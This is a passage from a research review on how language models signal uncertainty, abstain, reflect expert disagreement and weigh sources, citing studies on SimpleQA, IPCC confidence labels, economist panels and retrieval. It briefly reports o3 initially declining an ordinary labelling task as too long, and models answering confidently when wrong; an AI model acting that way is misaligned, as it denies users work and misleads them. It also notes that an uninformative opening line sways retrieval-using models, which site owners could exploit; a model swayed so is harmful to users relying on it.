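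Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but not how much it affects the models that companies release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy, so accuracy is evidently not all that matters. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. And a test with only three outcomes has no category for answers such as "probably Canberra, but check", which are often the most helpful.

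### Measurements from 2026

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple check in which each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no final answer if they didn't. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong and missing answers come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

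| Model | Without the check: right / wrong / no answer | With the check: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers by 30 points and right answers by 7. The variation between a model's answers therefore gives useful information about its accuracy that a single answer did not. Yet the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Between 9% and 20% of answers were still wrong after the check, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

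The researchers then told the models how they would be scored. With a penalty of one point per error, all four scored higher than they did under the same penalty when they weren't told about it. Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. So models can hold back to some extent when the instructions give them a reason to.

The models answered too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% sure. At a penalty of nine, fewer than 90% were right. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, but the comparison between models is rough because the researchers used default settings and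 did not adjust for cost.

Newer models have replaced all four, and a model can become more accurate without getting better at judging when to decline to answer. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions in a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest score at the time, according to Live in the Future, a technology site. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten instead of declining, a share known as the "hallucination rate". Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 right and about 38 wrong, and declined about five.

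Results are similar for practical questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers about public services with official government sources, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026). The models were mostly small or older ones, and included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. Many answers were correct, but the models attempted every question, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong, and rarely gave "I don't know" as an answer. Their answers were also highly inconsistent.

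### Answers that change from day to day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined consistency over a longer period. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria included consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer at different times and to different wordings, and transparency, which includes expressing uncertainty.

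Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or stated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped answering coherently.

An answer may change because the model samples its words at random, a search returns different pages, or the company has updated the product. This variation matters most when the tone stays the same. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer one day in seven, as confidently as it gave the right answer on the other days, a person who asked once would have a 14% chance of being misled and no way of noticing. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

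The version tested also matters. In a separate analysis, Full Fact found that chatbots repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images. Google objected that the researchers had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that its public website had consistently debunked the same claims. The objection is partly fair, but Full Fact had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the newest generation, alongside two older models.

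### Do models know how sure climate scientists are?

Even a model that could predict exactly how reliable its own answers are might not be able to predict how sure the experts are. The best-known test of whether models can predict expert confidence is CLIMATEX, the set of 8,094 IPCC sentences in which the model has to supply the missing confidence label. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 got 47% right. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models, using the same 300 test sentences and four labels (low, medium, high and very high).

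| Who or what chose the labels | Right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large, a small older model trained on the other 7,794 sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| A keyword program that o3 wrote | 40.7% |
| Three lay people | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Without search, the best model was right 48.7% of the time. By then the IPCC had published all three reports, so the newer models' training data probably included many of these sentences. A model that had memorised the reports word for word would have scored far higher.

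Some of that success may come from the wording of the sentences rather than knowledge of the evidence. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, its first reply was that the task would take too long. After repeated requests, it wrote a short program that rated sentences by keyword, choosing "high" for "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". The program did slightly better than the lay people, even though its rules mix up the IPCC's two scales ("very likely" expresses a probability, not a level of confidence). RoBERTa has probably learned how IPCC authors write, since this small model beat much larger ones after training on similar sentences.

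It is hard to tell what score would count as good, because nobody has measured how well climate scientists would do on sentences from outside their own specialities. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the scientists might do poorly too. The three lay people are too few to make a strong comparison.

Nearly all the models overstated the experts' confidence, especially on statements with low and medium labels. Part of this would happen with any imprecise judge. Someone who knew nothing and always answered "high" would overrate every low and medium statement and underrate every very high one. The average over all statements is therefore a better measure. Lacombe and colleagues counted low as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, and compared each model's average with the IPCC's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was too high by 0.07 of a level, GPT-4o's by 0.28, and that of Llama 3 70B, a model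 from Meta, by 0.44. Most of the models were therefore overconfident overall, but usually by well under half a level.

The averages hide the errors that matter most to a reader, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A model misleads readers both when it describes a low-confidence finding as well supported and when it describes a very-high-confidence finding as merely probable. In the 2023 study, the models could also reply that they didn't know, but they did so for at most 4% of statements. The instructions had described them as knowledgeable climate assistants, which may have discouraged that answer. The newer models fairly often declined to rate satirical news items and meaningless sentences, so they could recognise some statements that no expert would have rated.

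### Longer reasoning and the cancer test

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Lacombe and colleagues varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could write. With no reasoning, it labelled 41.7% of the climate statements correctly. With 64 to 192 tokens, roughly 50 to 150 words, it reached 45.0%. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and slowly recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also grew more overconfident at first, from 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning to 21.3% above at 384 tokens.

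The researchers conclude that longer reasoning impairs calibration, but their curve comes from one model. With 300 statements, each percentage has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the early gain could be chance, although the fall from 45.0% to 35.7% is less likely to be. The recovery also shows that more reasoning did not always make the labels worse. One explanation for the fall is that the task depends more on remembering what the IPCC concluded than on working anything out, so a long argument may only give the model more reasons to believe a statement that already sounds plausible. Reasoning helped much more on Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, where a model could use it to check the answer.

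To test whether the results held outside climate science, Lacombe and colleagues used 1,053 classifications by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. The agency groups substances and exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is for established human carcinogens, Group 2A for probable ones and Group 2B for possible ones. Group 3 is for items the agency cannot classify on the available evidence, and Group 4 is for items that probably do not cause cancer.

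Like the IPCC's confidence levels, the groups do not show how large an effect is. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because there is strong evidence that each causes cancer, although smoking causes far more cases.

Gemini 2.5 Flash put 66.9% of the items in the right group without reasoning and 62.4% with it, while its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. Its accuracy was higher than on the climate statements, but a high score is easier to get here. Almost half of IARC's items are in Group 3, so a model that always chose Group 3 would score nearly 50%. The full list is also public and widely copied, and its entries are short names that are easier to memorize than IPCC sentences.

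### Did the search find evidence or the answer?

In the CLIMATEX study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack access to the right evidence more than the ability to judge it. But every test sentence comes from a public report that prints the confidence label in brackets after the sentence, so a search for the sentence may also return its label.

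Lacombe and colleagues did not report a test that separates these explanations. Finding the labels could account for the result even if Gemini weighed no evidence. If search turned up the label for 79% of the sentences, and Gemini did no better than before on the remaining 21%, it would score 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.487, or about 89%.

A fairer test would block pages that contain the IPCC's text and let the model search the underlying studies. Another would use statements from the next IPCC assessment just before publication, when the studies are available but the final confidence labels are not. If a model still agreed with the IPCC authors' labels on nearly nine statements in ten, it would have shown something like expert judgement. This would also be evidence against the claim by Skea and colleagues that models' architecture prevents them from assigning confidence levels. The existing scores neither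 support nor refute that claim.

When a reader only wants to know how certain the IPCC is about a climate finding, a model should find the panel's own rating and link to it rather than guess. But if no panel has rated the claim, the 48.7% is probably a better guide to the model's performance than the 89.3%.

### "I don't know" and "nobody knows"

Most everyday health questions have no label as convenient as the IPCC's. McNeil (2026) claims in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that AI almost never answers such questions with "we don't know". In 2018, McNeil founded Metafact, which has experts review health claims, and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of its AI competitors. The evidence is still worth considering, but it needs a closer look because of that interest.

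McNeil first argues that much medical knowledge is uncertain. In a random sample of Cochrane reviews covering 1,567 treatments and other interventions, about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome. Certainty was moderate for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%. McNeil goes too far in inferring that models misinform people about the 90% of health knowledge that falls short of high certainty. Moderate certainty means that the estimate is probably close to the truth, so a plain answer with a brief caveat would usually be adequate. Cochrane reviews also tend to address open questions rather than settled ones such as whether insulin helps in type 1 diabetes, so the share of uncertain answers among all health questions may well be smaller.

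The second part of the case is a study in *BMJ Open*, in which researchers put 50 health questions to five free chatbots in February 2025. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two-thirds of those on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. But by McNeil's account, every question had a clear answer based on evidence, and the researchers had worded each one to push the chatbot towards a wrong answer. The chatbots should therefore have given the correct answer rather than said that nobody knows. The study shows that they often gave poor answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise an open question. McNeil doubts that newer models would do better, but has not repeated the study.

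Research on diagnosis offers better support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes its conclusion that clinicians keep several possible diagnoses in mind and refine them as they learn more, whereas language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". One would expect this pattern if post-training rewards definite answers. But the finding concerns doubt about an individual patient, which another examination or blood test might remove, while McNeil's claim is about doubts that remain after a search of all the published research.

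"I don't know" is the right reply when an answer exists but the model lacks it, as with Adam Kalai's birthday, while "nobody knows" is right when experts agree that the evidence is too thin. A model needs knowledge to give the second reply correctly. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" whenever it was less than 75% sure might still report a weak finding about magnesium and sleep as fact if most of its training text did. A model that called every health question uncertain would sometimes be right by luck, but it would mislead people about vaccines.

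Hospitals could measure the first kind of doubt while a model is in use. CancerConnect, summarising a May 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggests recording how often a medical system expresses uncertainty and comparing this with its accuracy and with patient outcomes. Measuring the second kind would require comparing the uncertainty a model expresses with experts' ratings of the evidence, on both settled and uncertain questions. A model would pass only if it said "nobody knows" about the uncertain questions and gave a direct answer to the settled ones.

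## Can a model report that experts disagree?

When experts disagree on a question, an accurate reply gives the main positions and roughly how much support each one has. "I don't know" and "nobody knows" are both poor replies to such a question.

A model can reflect a split among experts either by varying its answers across requests in proportion to expert opinion or by describing the split in a single answer. Suppose 60% of specialists favour theory A, 30% favour B and 10% favour C. A model that varied its answers in these proportions would tell six in ten users that A is right, without mentioning that B and C have supporters. Such variation is useful to researchers who simulate surveys, but someone who asks only once needs the model to describe the split.

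### How a majority answer arises

Suppose a model has learned the 60/30/10 split and gives the three theories those probabilities as its next token. The software around the model still has to pick one. It can always take the likeliest, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how much the draw favours likely answers. At temperature *T*, an answer with probability *p*ᵢ comes up with probability

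*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At low temperatures, users hear only about the theory that most specialists favour, although the evidence for it is no better than before. At high temperatures, a model overstates the support for C and is more likely to produce nonsense.

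Post-training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the usual scoring formula, A's score (*r*A) exceeds B's (*r*B) by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Developers commonly train the model to earn high scores, minus a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The model that best balances the two multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((*r*A − *r*B)/*β*). If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, so the model gives A 99% of the time.

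Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training of this kind fits the average preference and treats differences between people as noise. They also report early evidence that standard post-training makes the spread of a model's answers less like the spread of answers in a population.

### Models describe a split better than they reproduce it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure it had been given. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probabilities directly.

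The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues asked five models to match the survey answers of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. They measured the error as half the sum of the differences between the real and predicted shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. (Always answering A in the 60/30/10 example would score 0.4.) GPT-4 scored 0.23 when it wrote out percentages, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.55 when the researchers read its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.36. GPT-4 could therefore describe these groups' opinions fairly well, but its token probabilities were less accurate than equal shares.

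Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a similar gap in three more recent open models. The models described how people in each of 66 countries and regions would answer questions from the World Values Survey, and also answered as a typical member of each group. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model was most likely to give in that role differed from the one it had described as most common. For example, a model might say that most Egyptians disagree with a claim, but agree with it when answering as an Egyptian.

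A description can also match real opinion by accident. When Liu and colleagues compared one model's general description of opinion with each country's answers, Mongolia was the second-closest match out of 66 countries, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so a description that gives every option a similar share fits them well. A model that described every academic field as evenly divided would likewise look well informed if researchers tested it only on contested questions.

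### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

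If a user asks once what happens in a quantum measurement, only an Overton-pluralistic model would reliably show that physicists disagree, because it would describe both collapse and branching worlds. A steerably pluralistic model would answer from the collapse view if the user asked it to. If 40% of physicists favoured collapse, a distributionally pluralistic model would give collapse as the answer in 40% of its replies.

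Whether a model reports expert disagreement accurately depends largely on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers for which the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and those that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. The second criterion suits questions of value, but on a factual question it could admit a popular error, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Listing two positions can also create false balance, because the list looks the same whether experts divide 50–50 or 95–5. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that a model state the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that models of the time struggled to do so.

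Overton pluralism may need the least change to current training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that it is compatible with ordinary post-training, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

Recent tests check how complete such answers are. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answer with a reference set of views that people support. Coverage is the share of those views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's views that belong to the set. If experts hold four positions and a model lists five, including three of the experts' four, its coverage is 75% and its validity 60%. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two similar tests. OvertonBench measures coverage using human judgements, while PluralEval extracts opinions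 from crowd discussions and uses a model to judge which of them an answer expresses.

A model could do well on these tests and still mislead people about what experts think. The opinions in a crowd discussion may not be those of specialists. Coverage and validity also don't measure how much support each view has, so an answer that gave equal space to a view with 90% support and one with 2% could score 100% on both measures.

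### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Expert disagreement is unusually well documented in economics. A forum at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, financial regulation and other policies. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 45,983 responses from these economists, covering 885 propositions from 2011 to 2026, with answers from 15 models made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain the choice in a sentence or two and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

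The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time, and were within one step of it on 78% to 97% of propositions. An individual economist gave the most common answer only 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than the economists did. This lead is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always predicted the most common answer would score 100%, which is impossible for a group of people who disagree. The score measures how well a model identifies the leading view, but not whether it can report the others.

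The table shows how often economists and models chose each option. The models could not decline to give an opinion, so the third column gives the economists' shares excluding those who declined.

| Answer | Economists | Economists who gave an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
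| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

Gürdal and Torul attribute the near absence of "strongly agree" to post-training that discourages strong opinions. They also ran every model at temperature 0, which always selects the likeliest option, and this could explain some of the absence. If a model gave "agree" a probability of 45% and "strongly agree" 40% on every proposition that economists broadly support, it would never choose "strongly agree". Repeating the questions at a higher temperature would help to separate the two explanations.

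Models also chose "uncertain" about half as often as the economists who gave an opinion, but the rate varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for 32.9% of propositions and Grok 4.1 for 0.7%. A user who relied on Grok 4.1 would rarely have learned that an economic question was open.

The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul tested whether the models were less confident when the economists were divided. They coded the economists' votes from 1 to 5 and measured the spread on each proposition. When the standard deviation of the votes was one point higher, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was 2.5 points lower on the ten-point scale, but Grok 4.1's was only 0.7 points lower. A reader could therefore learn something about disagreement from Claude's stated confidence, but little from Grok's.

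### Recent questions or contested ones?

The models matched the economists less well on propositions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models do worse on contested questions, which have become more common, and not on recent questions as such. The average error grew by 0.007 of a step on the five-point scale with each year. Once they accounted for how far the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, the yearly increase shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant.

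A proposition's publication date may still matter for some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 of a step for propositions published just after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change significantly. The comparison covers only these two models, and both are old.

The link between disagreement and error is partly a result of how error is measured. Suppose 40% of economists agree with a proposition and 38% are uncertain. A model that answers "uncertain" is marked wrong, although nearly as many economists chose that answer as chose "agree". Even a model with perfect knowledge of the debate would therefore score worse as opinion became more divided. Agreement between pairs of economists also fell, from 46.5% on the least contested third of propositions to 31.2% on the most contested third. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish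 between agreeing with the leading view and being correct.

Consulting several models would not have recovered the economists' range of opinion, because models seem to share opinions as well as errors. On the most contested third of questions, two models gave the same answer 61.0% of the time, about twice as often as two economists did.

The study used a single prompt, left optional reasoning modes off and took one answer from each model on each proposition. It therefore cannot show whether a model's answers would vary as the economists' votes do, or whether a model could describe the split among the economists. The second question would be easy to test by asking each model what percentage of the panel chose each option. Given the results on public opinion, the models might describe the split considerably better than their own answers suggest.

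### Reading opinions from explanations

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' one- or two-sentence explanations might show stronger opinions than their votes. To measure this, they first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five reference explanations for each proposition, one for each possible vote. A second program converted these and the models' explanations into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers then calculated the similarity *s*ₖ between a model's explanation and each reference, on a scale where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and turned the five similarities into probabilities:

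*π*ₖ = e^(*s*ₖ/0.01) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/0.01)

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.82 to the "strongly agree" reference and 0.80 to the "agree" reference, the formula gives "strongly agree" about 7.4 times the probability of "agree".

By this method, the explanations had an average probability of 22.3% for "strongly agree", which the models almost never chose. Gürdal and Torul take this as evidence that models suppress convictions that their reasoning reveals. But the average probabilities for the five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", were 13.9%, 20.9%, 18.7%, 24.2% and 22.3%, not far from the 20% each that a method would produce if it could barely distinguish the options. The scores also matched the economists' most common answer only 28.5–38.3% of the time, much less often than the votes did. An explanation for agreeing with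 a tariff proposal probably uses much the same words as one for strongly agreeing, so the similarities may reflect vocabulary more than conviction.

There is also a circularity, as Gürdal and Torul point out, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the references and was one of the models tested. Researchers could check the method by applying it to comments that economists wrote alongside their votes. If it assigned "strongly agree" to many who had voted "agree", the method would be at fault.

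The same doubt applies to a finding about schools of thought. Most of the models voted slightly more often with economists from market-oriented "freshwater" institutions such as Chicago than with those from "saltwater" ones such as Harvard and MIT, but their explanations were closer to those of a simulated saltwater economist. A small difference in votes and a contrary result from an unproven method are weak evidence of any ideology, although Gürdal and Torul see a complex one in these results.

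### Why simulated experts agree too much

Simulated experts tend to vary less in their answers than real experts do, which statisticians call under-dispersion. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) measured it among chief financial officers in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. Since 2002, these executives have rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100 in a quarterly survey. For each of 6,075 responses, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a profile of the executive's company and told it to answer as that executive, using only information from before the survey.

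Within a typical quarter, the real answers had a standard deviation of 16.5 points and the simulated ones 12.3. On average, the simulated standard deviation was 75% of the real one. It was only 26% for executives answering for the first time, but 90% when GPT-5.4 could see a person's earlier answers.

Even a good forecaster would produce some of this narrowing. If a forecaster knows only the size and industry of an executive's company, the best prediction is close to the average, even though the executive may be a lifelong pessimist. If the available information explains a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, the best predictions have a standard deviation *R* times that of the answers. A ratio of 0.26 would therefore be right if a company profile explained about 7% of the variation. So GPT-5.4 was not necessarily biased towards the majority view, but anyone who treated its answers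 as a survey would have concluded that executives agreed more than they did.

### When a model's answers vary

A model's answers may vary even on questions that experts find easy, so varied answers don't prove that experts disagree. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared variation in models' answers with disagreement among experts. Six experts read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China and picked out the values, such as security or tradition, that mattered most to each person. The experts often disagreed. Four open models did the same task under eight combinations of prompt and text length, and the researchers checked whether each model's choices varied most for the values that most divided the experts.

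The models' variation correlated only moderately with the experts' disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.457 for the best model, Qwen3-30B, and lower for the other three. Qwen and Llama varied less overall than the experts did. A small DeepSeek model varied almost exactly as much as the experts, but its variation correlated least with their disagreement, and its choices were the least like theirs. These figures are rough because they come from 12 interviews and four modest models, but the DeepSeek result shows why the amount of variation is a poor measure on its own.

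Differences between models can be just as uninformative. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The models rated qualities such as optimism, clarity and political risk. The correlation between their rankings of the calls averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.85 for positive or negative tone to 0.23 for the share of specific words, such as names and dates.

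If the models had disagreed because some calls were ambiguous, analysts and investors should have disagreed about those calls too. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement and the later spread of analysts' forecasts, trading volume, or price swings. Forecasts depend on much besides the wording of one call, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. But the models agreed least on a task with an explicit counting rule, which left experts little to dispute, so much of the variation evidently came from the models themselves. A user who gets different answers from two models has a reason to check them, but cannot infer that experts disagree.

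### Mapping a dispute from its literature

A more promising approach is to have a model record what experts have written instead of giving its own opinion. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures too high for the standard theory to explain. Physicists have argued for decades about what causes this superconductivity.

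The researchers began with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine rival mechanisms. GPT-5-mini, guided by 25 worked examples, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, and for 1.79 mechanisms per paper on average.

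The resulting map shows a dispute that changed over time and differed between materials. Early papers mostly favoured the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After physicists discovered superconductivity in copper compounds in the late 1980s, support spread to several rival explanations, especially magnetic fluctuations and strong repulsion between electrons. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s brought new support for the vibration theory. If a model named only the most common mechanism overall as the cause of superconductivity, it would leave out these differences, and its answer would depend heavily on copper compounds, which dominate the literature.

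Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 papers with reworded prompts, different temperatures and other models. The overall ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and changing the model made the most difference. But all the models came from OpenAI, so they may misread papers in the same ways. The researchers judged the map plausible because it agreed with what specialists already believed, but they did not compare it with a survey of physicists.

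Even a perfect map of the papers would not show what share of physicists support each theory, since some physicists publish far more than others. The results also depend on the researchers' choices. In one version of the map, they gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, so that a technique introduced 20 years after another counted 2.7 times as much. This raised the support for charge-density waves, a periodic pattern in the electrons, as the mechanism in copper compounds. Cheng and colleagues caution that a theory is not true just because it appears often or prominently in the literature. Unlike a model's unaided answer, though, the map lets readers look up the papers behind each position and dispute the weights.

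### How varied are the claims in models' answers?

Most questions don't have a map of this kind, so what users learn about a debate depends on the range of claims in ordinary answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this range for 27 systems on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and historical events in 12 countries. They gave every system 200 differently worded requests about each topic, broke the replies into 70 million individual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

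Their measure of variety is e^*H*, where *H* is the semantic entropy of the claims, calculated with natural logarithms. It equals the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. For the three theories at the start of this section, it is about 2.5 with a 60/30/10 split, 1.8 after sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and 1 when the model always chooses the most likely answer.

Variety rose over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored at least 3,110. Retrieval increased variety considerably, presumably because the documents supplied claims the models would not otherwise have made. The increase was largest on topics with varied search results, such as those about the United States. Smaller models were more varied than larger ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to large models'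 greater capacity to memorise. Errors may also contribute, because the measure counts false claims the same as true ones.

These scores combine the replies to 200 requests, and one person sees only a tiny part of the range of claims in them. The scores count details as well as positions, so an answer could contain many different claims about the Berlin Wall and still omit historians' main disagreement about why it fell.

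Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied how much models' answers vary when users don't ask for variety. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but models asked ten times for a proof gave only Euclid's. When asked ten times to write about a well-known member of some profession, such as a chemist, the same model named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Raising the temperature added little variety.

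Asking for alternatives helped more. With ten replies in each case, every model named more people when the user kept asking for someone new, and follow-up requests worked better than asking for ten names at once. A user who suspects that experts disagree may therefore learn more by asking who disagrees and why, and then asking again. The extra answers need checking, though, since 71% of the names that one model, Qwen 2.5, gave under repeated requests were invalid. On a settled question, repeated requests could also lead a model to present a fringe or invented view as a serious rival to the consensus.

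## How do models weigh sources, peer review and retractions?

A model has to judge the sources behind a minority view to tell whether the view is serious or fringe. Specialists look at how a study was done, who did it, where it appeared and what happened to it after publication. The same information may be in a model's training text or in the pages a search returns, but the model may not use it.

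### Where source quality can enter

Developers usually filter training text by whole website or document, so a filter that keeps a medical journal also keeps its bad papers. Pretraining then gives more weight to claims that appear often, even if every page repeating a claim copied it from the same press release. Post-training can teach a model to cite respectable sources, but raters who don't open those sources will also reward citations that don't support the answer.

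When a model uses retrieval, source quality can affect which pages the search ranks highest and which of those pages the model follows. Researchers can test the effect on the model directly, because they can choose which pages to give it.

### What persuades a model when pages conflict

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of how models weigh sources. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. A model then read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and answered the question. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the other side and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported.

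The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references had little effect or lowered it. The researchers also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. A model's ratings may therefore be a poor guide to which pages influence its answers.

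Wan and colleagues conclude that models ignore features that people find important. But they had removed the pages' addresses and dates and told the models to use only the text supplied, so a careful person would also have had little basis for judging the sources. Anyone can add references to a page, so ignoring them is not clearly a mistake. The effect of the opening line is harder to defend, and any website owner could exploit it. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

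In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 downloadable models conflicting information, attributing each piece to an invented source. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

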